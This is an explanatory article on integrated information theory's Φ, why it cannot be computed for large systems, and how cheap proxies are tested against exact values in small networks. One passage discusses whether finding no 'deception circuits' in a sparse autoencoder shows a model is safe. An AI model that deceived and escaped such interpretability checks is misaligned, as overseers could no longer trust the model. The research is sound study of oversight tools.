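# When cheap measures of a system's internals track the quantities they stand for: integrated information and the validation of interpretability proxies

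## Integrated information and why it cannot be computed for large systems

Integrated information, written Φ (phi), measures how much a system as a whole specifies about its own past and future beyond what its parts specify. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced it in 2004 as the core of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, and he and his colleagues have revised the definition several times. Software can compute Φ exactly for a handful of elements that switch on and off, but nobody can compute it for a brain or for an artificial neural network of useful size.

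Researchers who want Φ for larger systems therefore use a proxy, a quantity that is easier to compute than the target quantity they want to know. A proxy is useful only if one can learn something about the target from it, which is hard to check when the target's value is unknown. Integrated information is a good case for studying this problem because, in very small networks, proxies can be compared with the exact value.

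### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Most of the measures in this field use three quantities from information theory. The first, entropy, measures uncertainty about a variable. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measured in bits because the logarithm is base two. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads three-quarters of the time has an entropy of 0.81 bits.

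Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains after learning X. Suppose a unit copies the result of a fair coin flip correctly three times in four. An observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the unit's state. Seeing the coin reduces this to 0.81 bits, so the mutual information is 0.19 bits.

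Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes: D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]. It is zero only when the two agree. With the biased coin as p and the fair coin as q, it is 0.19 bits, and swapping them gives 0.21 bits. Because the order matters, it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Mutual information is a special case, the divergence of the actual joint distribution of X and Y from the one they would have if independent.

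### The theory and the quantity

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, begin with properties that they take every experience to have, such as being specific and being a unified whole. They turn each property into a requirement on the causal organisation of a physical system. They conclude that an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects within a system that meets these requirements, and that Φ is the quantity of consciousness.

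Many researchers reject this. One well-known objection is that a plain grid of inactive logic gates can have an arbitrarily high Φ if it is large enough. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), who have some sympathy with the theory, reply in *Integrated information theory* that such a grid would have only a very bare experience. But they also argue that the formulas are not well defined for real physical systems. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, note that even the theory's status as science is contested, and treat integrated information purely as a problem of measurement. That is reasonable, because the quantity is defined for small networks whether or not it has anything to do with consciousness.

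Two networks can have the same mutual information between their present and next states but different integrated information. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, 2026) compares networks of three on-off units in which each unit copies the last state of one unit, correctly three times in four. In one network the units form a ring. In the other, two units copy each other and the third copies itself. If all present states are equally likely, the mutual information is 0.57 bits in both networks. But separating the self-copying unit from the pair loses no information, so the integrated information of that network as a whole is zero, compared with 0.49 for the ring.

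### Calculating Φ 3.0

Version 3.0 of the definition dates from 2014. *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard software for it and works through an example with three logic gates, A, B and C.

The input is a transition probability matrix, a table of the probability that the network moves from each of its states to each other state. Filling it in requires putting the network into every possible state and observing what follows, many times if the elements are noisy. A network of three on-off elements has 2³ = 8 states. The method assumes that elements don't influence one another within a time step and that the next state depends only on the present one.

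One then picks a candidate system, either the whole network or a subset of it, and holds everything outside it fixed. Any group of elements in the candidate can serve as a mechanism, and any group, the same or different, can serve as its purview, the elements whose past or future the mechanism's current state constrains. For each pairing, the software calculates a cause repertoire, which is a probability distribution over the purview's previous states, and an effect repertoire, which is a distribution over its next states. It assigns random states to elements outside the mechanism so that they contribute nothing, and it treats all previous states as equally likely beforehand. In the example, gate A is on, which rules out the two previous states in which B and C were both off and leaves the other six.

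To test whether the mechanism acts as a whole, the software cuts the mechanism and its purview into parts, replaces the connections between the parts with random noise, and recalculates the repertoire. It compares the intact and cut repertoires by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the number of elements whose states have to flip. It does this for every permitted cut. The cut that makes the least difference is the minimum information partition, and the difference it makes is the mechanism's integrated information, written with a lower-case φ. The minimum is used because almost any system looks unified when it is cut where the connections are strong. A system made of two unconnected halves scores zero, as it should, because one of the cuts runs between them. For the mechanism ABC with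 ABC as its purview, the least damaging cut detaches B from the purview, and φ for the effect is 1/4.

The software repeats this for every purview, keeps the cause purview and the effect purview with the highest φ, and assigns the mechanism the smaller of the two values. A mechanism is a concept if its value is above zero. In the example, all seven possible mechanisms except the pair AC are concepts. Together, the concepts make up the candidate system's cause-effect structure.

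The software then applies the same procedure to the candidate system as a whole. It divides the system in two, cuts all the connections that run in one direction between the parts, recalculates every concept, and measures how far the cause-effect structure has changed. It tries every such cut, and the smallest change is Φ. For the three gates, Φ is 1.92, and the cut that gives this value, the minimum information partition, severs the connections from A and B to C. Finally, the software repeats this for every subset of the network and selects the one with the highest Φ, called the major complex, which here is the full set of three gates.

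### What version 4.0 changed

The 2023 version still cuts the system and compares, but it changes most of the details. It replaces the earth mover's distance with the intrinsic difference, which *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (Langer, van Oostrum and Ay, 2024) gives as the maximum over states x of p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]. This is the largest single term of the Kullback-Leibler sum. For the biased and fair coins it is 0.44, while the whole sum is 0.19. The unit is now called the ibit, or intrinsic bit, because the values do not add up as ordinary bits do.

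The cuts are also more varied. A partition may have two or more parts, and each part loses its inputs, its outputs or both. Cutting more connections tends to do more damage, so Albantakis and colleagues choose the minimum information partition after dividing the damage from each cut by the number of connections it could affect. They then report the undivided damage for that partition.

The most important change for anyone comparing values is that IIT 4.0 replaces the single Φ of IIT 3.0 with two quantities. System integrated information, φs, is the loss across the system's minimum information partition, and it determines which subset of the network counts as the system. Φ is now the sum of the φ values of all the distinctions (roughly the old concepts) and relations (the ways in which distinctions overlap). It therefore measures how much structure there is, rather than how much a structure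 changes under a cut, so a proxy that closely tracks Φ in one version need not track it in the other.

The definition of integrated information is still changing. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, added the requirement that a system leave itself some alternative states, and capped φs accordingly. For a ring of n units that copy one another with reliability η, Tanabe derived the exact revised φs, which is the smaller of 2ηⁿ log₂(2η) and −n log₂ η. With perfect copying, the first expression is 2 and the second is 0, so the cap lowers φs from 2 ibits to 0 for a noiseless ring of three or more units. Researchers also dispute whether any one version is the right target, or is definite enough to be one.

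### Where the cost comes from

Bipartitions, which divide a system's n elements into two non-empty groups, are the simplest partitions to count. Each element can go to one side or the other, which gives 2ⁿ assignments. Swapping the sides gives the same division, so only half of these are distinct, and one of those has an empty side. That leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 bipartitions.

| Elements (n) | Bipartitions | n × 53ⁿ | Entries in the transition matrix (n × 2ⁿ) |
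|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 160 |
| 10 | 511 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 10,240 |
| 20 | 524,287 | 6.1 × 10³⁵ | 21 million |
| 100 | 6.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.7 × 10¹⁷⁴ | 1.3 × 10³² |

A computer that tested a billion bipartitions a second would need some 20 trillion years for 100 elements, more than a thousand times the age of the universe. For 20 elements, the bipartitions alone would be easy to test, but Φ requires much more computation because its searches are nested. Choosing a candidate system, and a mechanism and a purview within it, leaves five possibilities for each element. It may be outside the candidate, or inside it and in the mechanism, the purview, both or neither. That gives 5ⁿ combinations, or nearly ten million for n = 10. Each element inside the candidate also falls on one side or the other of the system-level cut, which raises the count to 9ⁿ, or about 3.5 billion for n = 10. This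 count leaves out the cuts of each mechanism and purview, and the earth mover's distance, which itself takes a lot of computation.

Mayner and colleagues put the growth of the whole calculation for Φ 3.0 at n × 53ⁿ. This is a growth rate for unfavourable cases and not a count of operations, but it means that every added element multiplies the work by more than 53. A machine a million times faster would handle three more elements. Their timings show the same thing on a small scale. For noisy gates in a ring with connections both ways, a computer with 32 processor cores took about 1 second for three elements, 16 seconds for five and 2.75 hours for seven. If the growth from five to seven simply continued, nine elements would take about ten weeks and eleven more than a century. Much depends on the wiring, because the software can skip whole branches of the search when connections are missing,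 and the practical limit they give is 10 to 12 elements. PyPhi also offers shortcuts, such as testing only the cuts that isolate a single element. On the seven-element ring this brought 2.75 hours down to about 38 minutes, which helps but leaves the growth exponential. (How accurate the shortcuts are is a separate matter.)

The search for the minimum information partition is no easier in version 4.0. Tanabe enumerated the distinct directed cuts and found 22 for three units, 1,061 for five and 510,313 for eight, compared with only 127 bipartitions for eight units. Beyond four units, the number of cuts grows by a larger factor with each added unit over the range Tanabe counted. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) gives the order of growth as n factorial.

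Work from 2025 and 2026 has not raised the size limit for networks in general. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) still puts the limit of exact evaluation at "roughly a dozen units". He and colleagues, who needed exact values of φs for thousands of networks, kept to four and five units. For special families of networks, however, mathematicians can now go beyond this limit by using proofs instead of enumeration. Tanabe's formula holds for a copying ring of any length. Mayeux studied a ring in which each unit takes the exclusive-or of itself and its next two neighbours (it turns on when an odd number of the three are on). Mayeux used a computer-checked proof to show that, with all units on, Φ 4.0 is above 26 million for 20 units and above 10⁴⁶ for 40. The proof covers every ring of at least eight units whose length is not a multiple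 of three, although the bound only becomes informative at 13 units. Because these networks are deterministic, they would have a φs of zero under the 2025 revision. The results also depend on regular wiring, and neither a brain nor a trained network has wiring nearly that regular.

### Needing the whole transition matrix

Even with unlimited computing time, Φ could not be calculated for most systems, because the calculation needs the complete transition probability matrix. That matrix includes how the system would behave in states it never visits, and if an experimenter cannot find this out, a faster algorithm will not help. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (Nilsen, Juel and Marshall, 2019) lists this requirement separately from the amount of computation. The distinction matters because a proxy may remove one obstacle and leave the other in place.

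The table above gives the size of the matrix in its most compact form, with one probability per element for each state of the network. Twenty elements are manageable if one has the wiring diagram or can set the elements at will, but neither is possible in living tissue. The definition requires the probabilities that follow when an experimenter imposes each state, whereas a recording contains only the states that happened to occur, along with any correlations produced by outside influences. Mayner and colleagues caution that matrices estimated from recordings such as EEG may violate the method's assumptions.

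Studies of neural data avoid this problem by analysing very small systems, typically of four or five elements. Onoda (2026), in *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, used recordings from the visual cortex of 19 mice, with an average of 78 neurons per session. Onoda pooled the neurons of four cortical layers into four elements, counted an element as on if any of its neurons fired within a window of 10 to 100 milliseconds, and estimated a 16-by-16 matrix from the observed transitions. The calculation from this matrix is exact, but it applies to a four-element summary of the recording, not to the recorded circuit. This gap is part of what Barrett and colleagues mean when they write that nobody has computed the theory's quantities for a real physical system.

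More data cannot make up for missing access to part of a system. Researchers examined a four-unit network in which the experimenter records only three units. In one configuration, any valid 95% confidence interval for φs must have an expected width of at least 1.02 bits, however long the recording. The maximum for any four-unit system is 1.21 bits, so the experimenter learns almost nothing about φs. Outward behaviour can be even less informative. The same researchers built a recurrent network (one with feedback loops) and a feed-forward chain that respond identically to every input at a chosen delay, but φs is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain.

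Both obstacles also arise outside theories of consciousness. People who study artificial neural networks, or who oversee AI systems and have to decide whether to trust them, also want quantities that they can define but cannot compute. One example is the size of the smallest set of components that carries out a given task inside a language model, which He and colleagues treat as the same kind of measurement problem as integrated information. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, the natural components are 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. These heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. He and colleagues tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads, but for the full set of 144 they could rule out only single heads and pairs. Researchers can inspect and set every internal value of an artificial network, an advantage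 neuroscientists lack. But there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so even a fully visible model has to be judged from samples, using a measure that is easier to compute than the quantity one wants.

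## What it means for a cheap measure to track an expensive one

How a proxy goes wrong depends on how researchers simplified the measurement. They may keep the definition of the target quantity but shorten the calculation, replace the definition, rely on a sample, or only calculate bounds on the target.

### Four kinds of proxy

An approximation keeps the target's definition but assumes something about the system that reduces computation. PyPhi's cut-one shortcut, which tests only the cuts that isolate a single element, is exact if the least damaging cut is one of them. In a network of two tightly connected three-element groups joined by weak links, the least damaging cut probably runs between the groups. The shortcut doesn't test that cut, so the reported Φ is too high. Nilsen and colleagues also examined a shortcut that assumes a cut never creates new concepts, and another that takes the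 whole network to be the major complex.

A heuristic measure is defined differently from its target, but its users expect the two to rise and fall together. Researchers have used Lempel-Ziv complexity this way. It reflects how poorly a recording of a network's activity compresses. A network with a rich set of states produces activity that is hard to compress, but so does random noise. Nilsen and colleagues point out that one cannot distinguish the two cases from the recording alone. Collecting more data does not help, because the problem is the measure's definition.

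An estimator computes a value from a finite sample, so it has sampling error. A sound estimator improves as the sample grows, but even a nearly perfect model of a system can give a poor value for the target. This happens with φs because version 4.0 of the theory selects a cut by its damage per connection but sets φs to the cut's total damage. Suppose one cut does 0.2 bits of damage over two connections and another does 0.6 bits over six. Both do 0.1 bits per connection, so a tiny change in the network can switch which cut is selected and move φs from 0.2 to 0.6. He and colleagues found 849 such jumps, which they call cliffs, in a search of 400 random networks, and 99% of them changed φs by 25% to 100%. They also fitted model networks to about 262,000 observed transitions. The fitted networks predicted behaviour almost perfectly, but 1% of them gave values of φs that were wrong by more than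 20%.

A bound always lies on one side of the target, so it cannot be wrong, but it can be too loose to be useful. Zero, for example, is a lower bound on the Φ of every system. The Φ of any subset of a network is a better lower bound on the Φ of the major complex, the highest-scoring subset. The same shortcut can be a bound in one version of the theory and only an estimate in another. The cut-one shortcut gives an upper bound on Φ in version 3.0, since leaving out some cuts cannot lower the minimum. It can overestimate or underestimate φs in version 4.0, because the cut that does the least damage per connection may not be the one that does the least damage in total.

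A bound may also work where an estimate fails. He and colleagues studied a network at a discontinuity, where φs is 1.13 bits but drops to 0.33 after an arbitrarily small change. Estimates of φs there were wrong by 0.80 bits. Lower bounds calculated from 65,536 transitions put φs above 0.31 bits in every dataset, which is correct for both values.

Barrett and colleagues use "approximation" more strictly. They require that both quantities be well defined and that the largest possible difference between them can be bounded. Newton's theory of gravitation approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket, because physicists can calculate how far the two predicted paths will diverge. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living, since no formula connects them. Under this definition, the shortcuts for Φ are not yet approximations, because nobody has bounded their errors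 in general. The strict usage matters most for brains, where Φ itself may not be well defined. In small networks, the looser usage does little harm if the assumption behind each shortcut is stated.

### Several gaps in one number

A single reported value often contains more than one of these faults. Barrett and colleagues give the example of transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of one signal helps to predict a second signal beyond what the second signal's own past predicts. An estimate from two EEG channels has sampling error because the recording is finite. If the estimate uses Granger causality, which fits a linear model, it also leaves out any nonlinear influence. Interpreting the result as the flow of information between two regions of cortex is a heuristic step, because no exact relation connects scalp voltages to information in neurons. A longer recording would reduce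 the sampling error but not the other two faults.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) measured gaps of this sort one by one. Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a trained network would change if one training example were missing. Earlier researchers had compared these estimates with the results of actual retraining, often found poor agreement, and concluded that the method was fragile.

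Bae and colleagues divided the disagreement between the method's estimates and retraining into five parts. Two are calculation errors, because the method replaces a curve with a straight line and solves a large set of equations only roughly. The other three arise because the method and retraining measure different things. Retraining starts from scratch, while the method starts from the finished network. The method also includes a term that keeps the new network close to the old one. And if the original training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of further training. These three differences accounted for most of the disagreement in the neural networks they tested. For one small network that classified handwritten digits, the estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch, but 0.98 with a redefined target that allowed for the three differences. A better equation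 solver would have reduced the disagreement very little. The redefined target is useful only if it suits the purpose, and Bae and colleagues argue that it does for finding influential or mislabelled examples.

### Grades of tracking

A proxy P can agree with a target T in several respects, listed here roughly from the most demanding to the least.

| Grade | Condition | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
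| Equal value | P = T, within a stated tolerance | Using P in place of T |
| Linear relation | T = a + bP, with b above zero | Converting P into T, once a and b are known |
| Same order | P is higher for one system than for another exactly when T is | Ranking systems |
| Zero or not | P = 0 exactly when T = 0 | Finding the systems that lack the property |
| Direction of change | When one system changes, P rises exactly when T rises | Judging whether a change raised T |

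Equal values imply a linear relation, and a linear relation implies the same order. A proxy with the same order also puts every system with a target of zero at the bottom, so it separates them from the rest once someone has found where that group ends. Direction of change concerns one system at two times, so it follows from the same order only if the set of systems includes both the original and the changed version. It can also hold when the order fails. For example, a proxy that equals the target plus a constant that differs from system to system matches the direction of every change but may still rank the systems wrongly.

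Two measures can correlate strongly without giving equal readings. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. In 17 people the readings had a correlation of 0.94, but the smaller meter could read about 80 litres a minute below the larger one or 76 above it, which they judged unacceptable for clinical use. Part of this was noise within each meter, as two readings from the same small meter could differ by 56 litres a minute. They contrast this with a non-invasive oxygen monitor that stayed within about 3 percentage points of the established method, close enough to replace it. How much difference is acceptable depends on what the reading is for, and they advise deciding this before making the comparison.

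The zero-or-not grade matters when people search an AI model for something dangerous. Interpretability researchers often study a sparse autoencoder, a simpler network trained to reconstruct the activity inside a model from a small number of active features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers who find no "deception circuits" in such a stand-in may conclude that the original model is safe. They may do so only if a zero in the stand-in implies a zero in the model, and accurate reconstruction does not by itself establish that. (How often a proxy used as an alarm misses or misfires is a further matter.)

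Researchers can sometimes test whether a proxy moves in the right direction even when nobody can compute the quantity it stands for. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) does this for polysemanticity, the tendency of one feature to respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers measure polysemanticity with proxy scores because the true concepts in real models are unknown. The paper derives a tradeoff that polysemanticity must follow and checks whether the scores follow it too. None of the widely used scores clearly moved in the predicted direction. The worst, which uses a language model as judge, was also by far the most expensive, so a proxy's cost is a poor guide to its quality.

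### What a correlation coefficient measures

Most comparisons of proxies with targets report a correlation. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points on a scatter plot follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The coefficient is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line, and near 0 when there is no linear trend. The slope of the rising line doesn't matter, so a proxy that always gives half the target's value scores 1. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's formula applied to ranks instead of values, with tied systems sharing the average of the ranks they occupy. It is 1 whenever the two rankings match, even if the relation is a curve. Nilsen and colleagues used Pearson's coefficient for most of their approximations, which should be proportional to Φ, and Spearman's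 for the heuristic measures, which need not be.

Pearson and Spearman correlations can differ widely. For LeNet, an early image-recognition network, Bae and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.93 between the estimates and their redefined target, but a Spearman correlation of only 0.52. A few extreme points can produce this pattern because they dominate a straight-line fit even when the remaining points are poorly ordered.

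Both coefficients also depend on which systems are in the sample. In Bland and Altman's data, the correlation was 0.94 for everyone together, but 0.88 among people who blew less than 500 litres a minute and 0.90 among those who blew more. It was higher in the full group because that group covered a wider range, not because the meters agreed better.

Many zeros in the sample have a similar but much larger effect. Suppose 60 of 100 systems have a value of 0 on both the target and the proxy. The other 40 have distinct positive values on both measures, and within this group the two sets of values are unrelated. The 60 zeros occupy ranks 1 to 60, so each receives the average rank, 30.5. The positive systems occupy ranks 61 to 100 and have an average rank of 80.5. The average of all 100 ranks is 50.5, so each zero is 20 below it and the positive systems are on average 30 above it.

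The top of Pearson's formula is then 60 × 20² + 40 × 30² = 24,000 + 36,000 = 60,000. The order within the positive group adds nothing to this, because the two orders there are unrelated. The bottom of the formula has the same two terms plus the spread of the 40 ranks around their own average, which is (40³ − 40)/12 = 5,330. The two variables have identical spreads, so the square root of their product is just 65,330, and

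Spearman's ρ = 60,000 / 65,330 ≈ 0.92.

The proxy gives no information about which of two positive systems has the higher target value, yet its correlation with the target looks excellent. If it ranked the positive systems in reverse order, the coefficient would still be (60,000 − 5,330)/65,330, or 0.84. How well the proxy ranks the positive systems can change the coefficient by at most 0.08 in either direction.

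*Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (Arends, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that separates the contribution of the zeros from the association among the positive pairs. Its version of the coefficient does not correct for ties, so the maximum is below 1. In this example the coefficient is 3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72, which is again 92% of the maximum, 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. The association among the positive pairs is zero. Real comparisons with Φ can have the same problem because many small networks have a Φ of exactly 0. When Nilsen and colleagues removed the networks with a value of exactly 0 or 1, the correlations of all their heuristic measures fell.

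### Groups and individual cases

A correlation describes a set of systems, but the user of a proxy may have only one or two to judge. Kennaway (1998), in *Population statistics cannot be used for reliable individual prediction*, calculated how often the member of a random pair with the higher proxy value also has the higher target value. If the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution with Pearson correlation r, the proportion is arccos(−r)/π. With a correlation of 0.5, the proxy ranks the pair correctly two times in three, compared with one in two for guessing. With a correlation of 0.8, it is correct about four times in five, and 95% accuracy requires a correlation of 0.988.

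The 100 systems do not follow a normal distribution. They form 3,180 pairs whose targets differ. In 2,400 of these, one target is zero and the other positive, and the proxy always ranks the two systems correctly. In the other 780, both targets are positive, and the proxy is right half the time. Overall it is right for 88% of the pairs, which is also what Kennaway's formula gives for normally distributed quantities with the same Spearman correlation. But in the normal case the mistakes fall mostly on pairs whose targets are close together, whereas here they all fall on pairs of positive systems, including those whose targets are far apart.

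A relation found across a group may be absent or even reversed within individual members. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes an analysis in which people who felt more fear also tended to avoid more. But when individuals were followed over time, some showed no such relation, and a few avoided less when they were more afraid. Similarly, a proxy that ranks a thousand networks well may mislead someone about the effect of modifying one of them.

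Medicine has the most experience with this problem, because drug trials often use an early sign of benefit in place of survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. Those with no detectable tumour left afterwards have 0.44 times the rate of relapse and similar events seen in other patients. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events. One likely reason is that patients with milder disease do well on both measures whatever the treatment. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* therefore calls for evidence that the two measures are associated across patients and that treatment effects on them are also associated.

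### Is a high correlation enough in practice?

When we say that a proxy "tracks" a target, we therefore also have to say in what respect, over which systems and for what use. A practical person may object that this is fussy, because correlations of 0.9 are rare in most sciences and a proxy that is usually right is better than no measurement.

This is correct for some uses. In another group of breast cancer trials, Buyse and colleagues found that a treatment's effect on survival without recurrence explained 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival. They estimated that using the earlier outcome could halve the time until a trial's results are ready. Kennaway shows that even an imperfect proxy can save work as a screening test. With a correlation of 0.9, about 43% of cases have proxy values extreme enough to show with at least 95% confidence whether the target is above or below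 average, so only the rest need the expensive measurement.

But these successes depend on the details that the objection would leave out. In advanced colorectal cancer, the effect of treatment on the time before the disease worsened once explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. The same measure explained 46% in a later and larger set of trials, after more treatments had become available to patients whose disease had worsened. Screening also assumes that someone can measure the target in the doubtful cases, which is impossible for Φ in a large network. And a proxy that is good for one use may be worthless for another. In the 100-system example, where the correlation is 0.92, a researcher can rely on the proxy completely to discard the systems with a target of zero, but has a 1 in 40 chance of using it to pick the system with the highest target.

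## Cheap measures compared with exact Φ in small networks

Nilsen and colleagues made the most direct test of whether measures that are easier to compute track Φ. They generated 2,032 random networks small enough for exact calculation of Φ 3.0, computed fourteen of these measures on them, and correlated the results with Φ. They regard tracking Φ in small networks as a minimum requirement, because a measure that fails where researchers know the right answer should not be trusted in a brain. Even a measure that passes may still fail in large networks.

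### The networks and the standard

The sample contained 131 networks of three units, 675 of four, 866 of five and 360 of six. Each unit is either on or off. A connection is excitatory (weight 1) or inhibitory (weight −1), and no unit connects to itself. A unit turns on at the next step if the weights of its active inputs add up to at least 1. A unit whose only input is excitatory therefore copies that input, and a unit with only inhibitory inputs never turns on unless an experimenter switches it on. The networks have no noise, so each state always leads to the same next state. Nilsen and colleagues varied the density of connections and the share of inhibitory ones, and discarded any network that was a relabelled copy of another.

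They calculated Φ for 61,224 states of these networks. It averaged 0.015 in the three-unit networks and 0.386 in the six-unit ones. In more than half of the networks, the highest value in any state was exactly 0 or 1. A value of 0 means some cut does no damage, as in a feed-forward network. A value of 1 typically means the major complex is a one-way loop, in which each unit copies the one before it.

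Φ 3.0 is calculated for a single state of a network, but most of the cheap measures give one number for the whole network. Nilsen and colleagues compared those measures with peak Φ, the highest value a network has in any of its states. Nao Tsuchiya, who reviewed the paper, objected that a network with a high Φ in one state and almost none in the others would then count as highly conscious. They replied that they interpret peak Φ as a network's capacity for consciousness, not its present level. Peak Φ and mean Φ had a correlation of about 0.92, and the results hardly changed when they used the mean.

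### Shortcuts that keep the definition

Two of PyPhi's built-in shortcuts, cut-one and no-new-concepts, had correlations above 0.996 with Φ, whether Nilsen and colleagues compared them state by state or by peak. The no-new-concepts shortcut, which assumes that a cut never creates new concepts, gave values practically equal to Φ. The cut-one values were about 2% too high for single states and 4% too high for the peak. An overestimate was expected, since cut-one gives an upper bound in version 3.0.

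Two other approximations assume which units form the major complex instead of testing every subset. Taking the whole network as the complex gave a correlation of 0.977 with peak Φ and 0.936 state by state. The estimates were about a quarter of a unit too low, so a network with a peak Φ of 1 typically came out at about 0.73. They were low because a single idle unit makes the whole network reducible, even if the rest is tightly integrated. The iterative-cut approximation removes units that lack inputs, lack outputs or can never change state. It repeats this because each removal may leave another unit idle, then treats the remaining units as the complex. This raised the correlations to 0.987 and 0.955.

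Nilsen and colleagues also estimated peak Φ from a random sample of a network's states. The estimate's correlation with the actual peak rose from 0.688 with one state to 0.859 with five and 0.893 with fifteen. With five states, the estimate rose by only 0.26 for each unit of peak Φ, so these estimates can rank networks but cannot replace the peak value without rescaling.

These shortcuts don't make much larger networks accessible. A six-unit network has 62 ways to divide the units in two and cut the connections in one direction, and cut-one reduces these to 12. But every pairing of a mechanism with a purview still needs its own search for a minimum information partition, and the number of pairings grows exponentially with network size. Guessing the complex avoids calculations on smaller subsets but not on the largest one, which requires the most computation. Every shortcut also needs the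 full transition probability matrix. Nilsen and colleagues therefore expect only a marginal increase in the size of network that researchers can study.

### Heuristic measures

The heuristic measures take far less computation than exact Φ. Two of them describe differentiation, the variety of states that a network can enter. D1 is the number of states that have at least one predecessor, which may be the state itself. In a ring of three copying units, each of the eight states has a predecessor, so D1 is 8. In a chain where A feeds B and B feeds C, unit A has no input and always turns off, so only four states can come next and D1 is 4. D2 describes how different the possible next states are from one another. If uᵢ is the probability that unit i is on after a random starting state, then D2 = Σ uᵢ(1 − uᵢ). D2 is 0.75 for the ring, which is the maximum for three units, and 0.5 for the chain. In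 this example, both measures are higher for the ring than for the chain, as is Φ, which is 1 for the ring and 0 for the chain.

Five other measures need only a recording of the network's activity. They are the entropy of the visited states, Lempel-Ziv complexity, mutual information between the network's parts, stochastic interaction (the information about the next state lost by treating the parts separately) and Φ*. Φ* compares how well the past predicts the present with and without the influences between parts. To make the recordings, Nilsen and colleagues set each network to every possible state in turn, let it run, and joined the runs together. They had to keep resetting the networks because one without noise soon settles into a fixed state or a repeating cycle. They made every recording about 25,000 binary values long because the scores depend on the amount of data.

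They also included two older versions of the target. Φ 2.0 is the previous definition, and Φ 2.5 changes that definition to include effects as well as causes, as Φ 3.0 does. The table gives Spearman correlations with peak Φ.

| Measure | What it needs | All networks | Without networks whose peak Φ is 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ 2.0 (peak) | Transition matrix | 0.838 | below 0.616 |
| Φ 2.5 (peak) | Transition matrix | 0.832 | below 0.616 |
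| Reachable states, D1 | Transition matrix | 0.827 | 0.703 |
| Φ* | Recording | 0.816 | 0.698 |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | Recording | 0.722 | 0.616 |
| Variance of units, D2 | Transition matrix | 0.718 | below 0.616 |
| Entropy of visited states | Recording | 0.711 | below 0.616 |
| Stochastic interaction | Recording | 0.537 | below 0.616 |
| Mutual information | Recording | 0.306 | below 0.616 |

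Φ* is derived from Φ 2.0, and even the exact Φ 2.0 reaches only 0.838. Φ* reaches 0.816 from a recording, so most of its shortfall probably comes from the change of definition between versions 2.0 and 3.0, and a better estimator would not remove that part. Φ 2.5, which makes the old definition more like the new one, did not help either.

The last column matters more for comparing integrated networks with one another. Nilsen and colleagues conclude that large clusters of unintegrated and circular networks had influenced the original correlations. The unintegrated networks cluster at 0, which is the problem described in the previous section, and the circular ones form a second cluster at 1. Correlations normally fall somewhat when a sample covers a narrower range, but those for the shortcuts that keep the definition of Φ hardly changed. A correlation of 0.7 is also modest for judging individual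 networks. By Kennaway's formula for normally distributed quantities, a measure with that correlation puts a random pair in the right order about three times in four.

No heuristic measure tracked Φ from state to state. Φ 2.0 came closest, with a correlation of 0.622, followed by Φ 2.5 with 0.473. Nilsen and colleagues also computed the recording-based measures from only the run that followed each starting state, but in general the results did not predict Φ in that state. These measures need a run of states because a single on-off pattern has no entropy and nothing to compress. But the run soon enters a cycle, and runs from many different starting states can end in the same cycle. The measures can at best estimate what a network is capable of, whereas in integrated information theory, consciousness is what the network specifies in its current state.

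### Low scores are more informative than high scores

For most of the heuristic measures, networks with low scores had a low peak Φ, but networks with high scores had peak values spread over a wide range. These measures could therefore be used to screen out networks with low Φ, but not to identify those with high Φ. The entropy of visited states, stochastic interaction and mutual information did not show this pattern. Nilsen and colleagues recommend the better measures for comparing groups of networks or as negative markers, and consider them unreliable for individual networks.

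For D1 and D2, part of the explanation is mathematical. Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi (2016), in *Integrated Information and State Differentiation*, proved that the mean Φ of a network of n on-off units, taken over all its states, cannot exceed

(2ⁿ − 1) × (n/2) × [n × D1/2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2 × D2].

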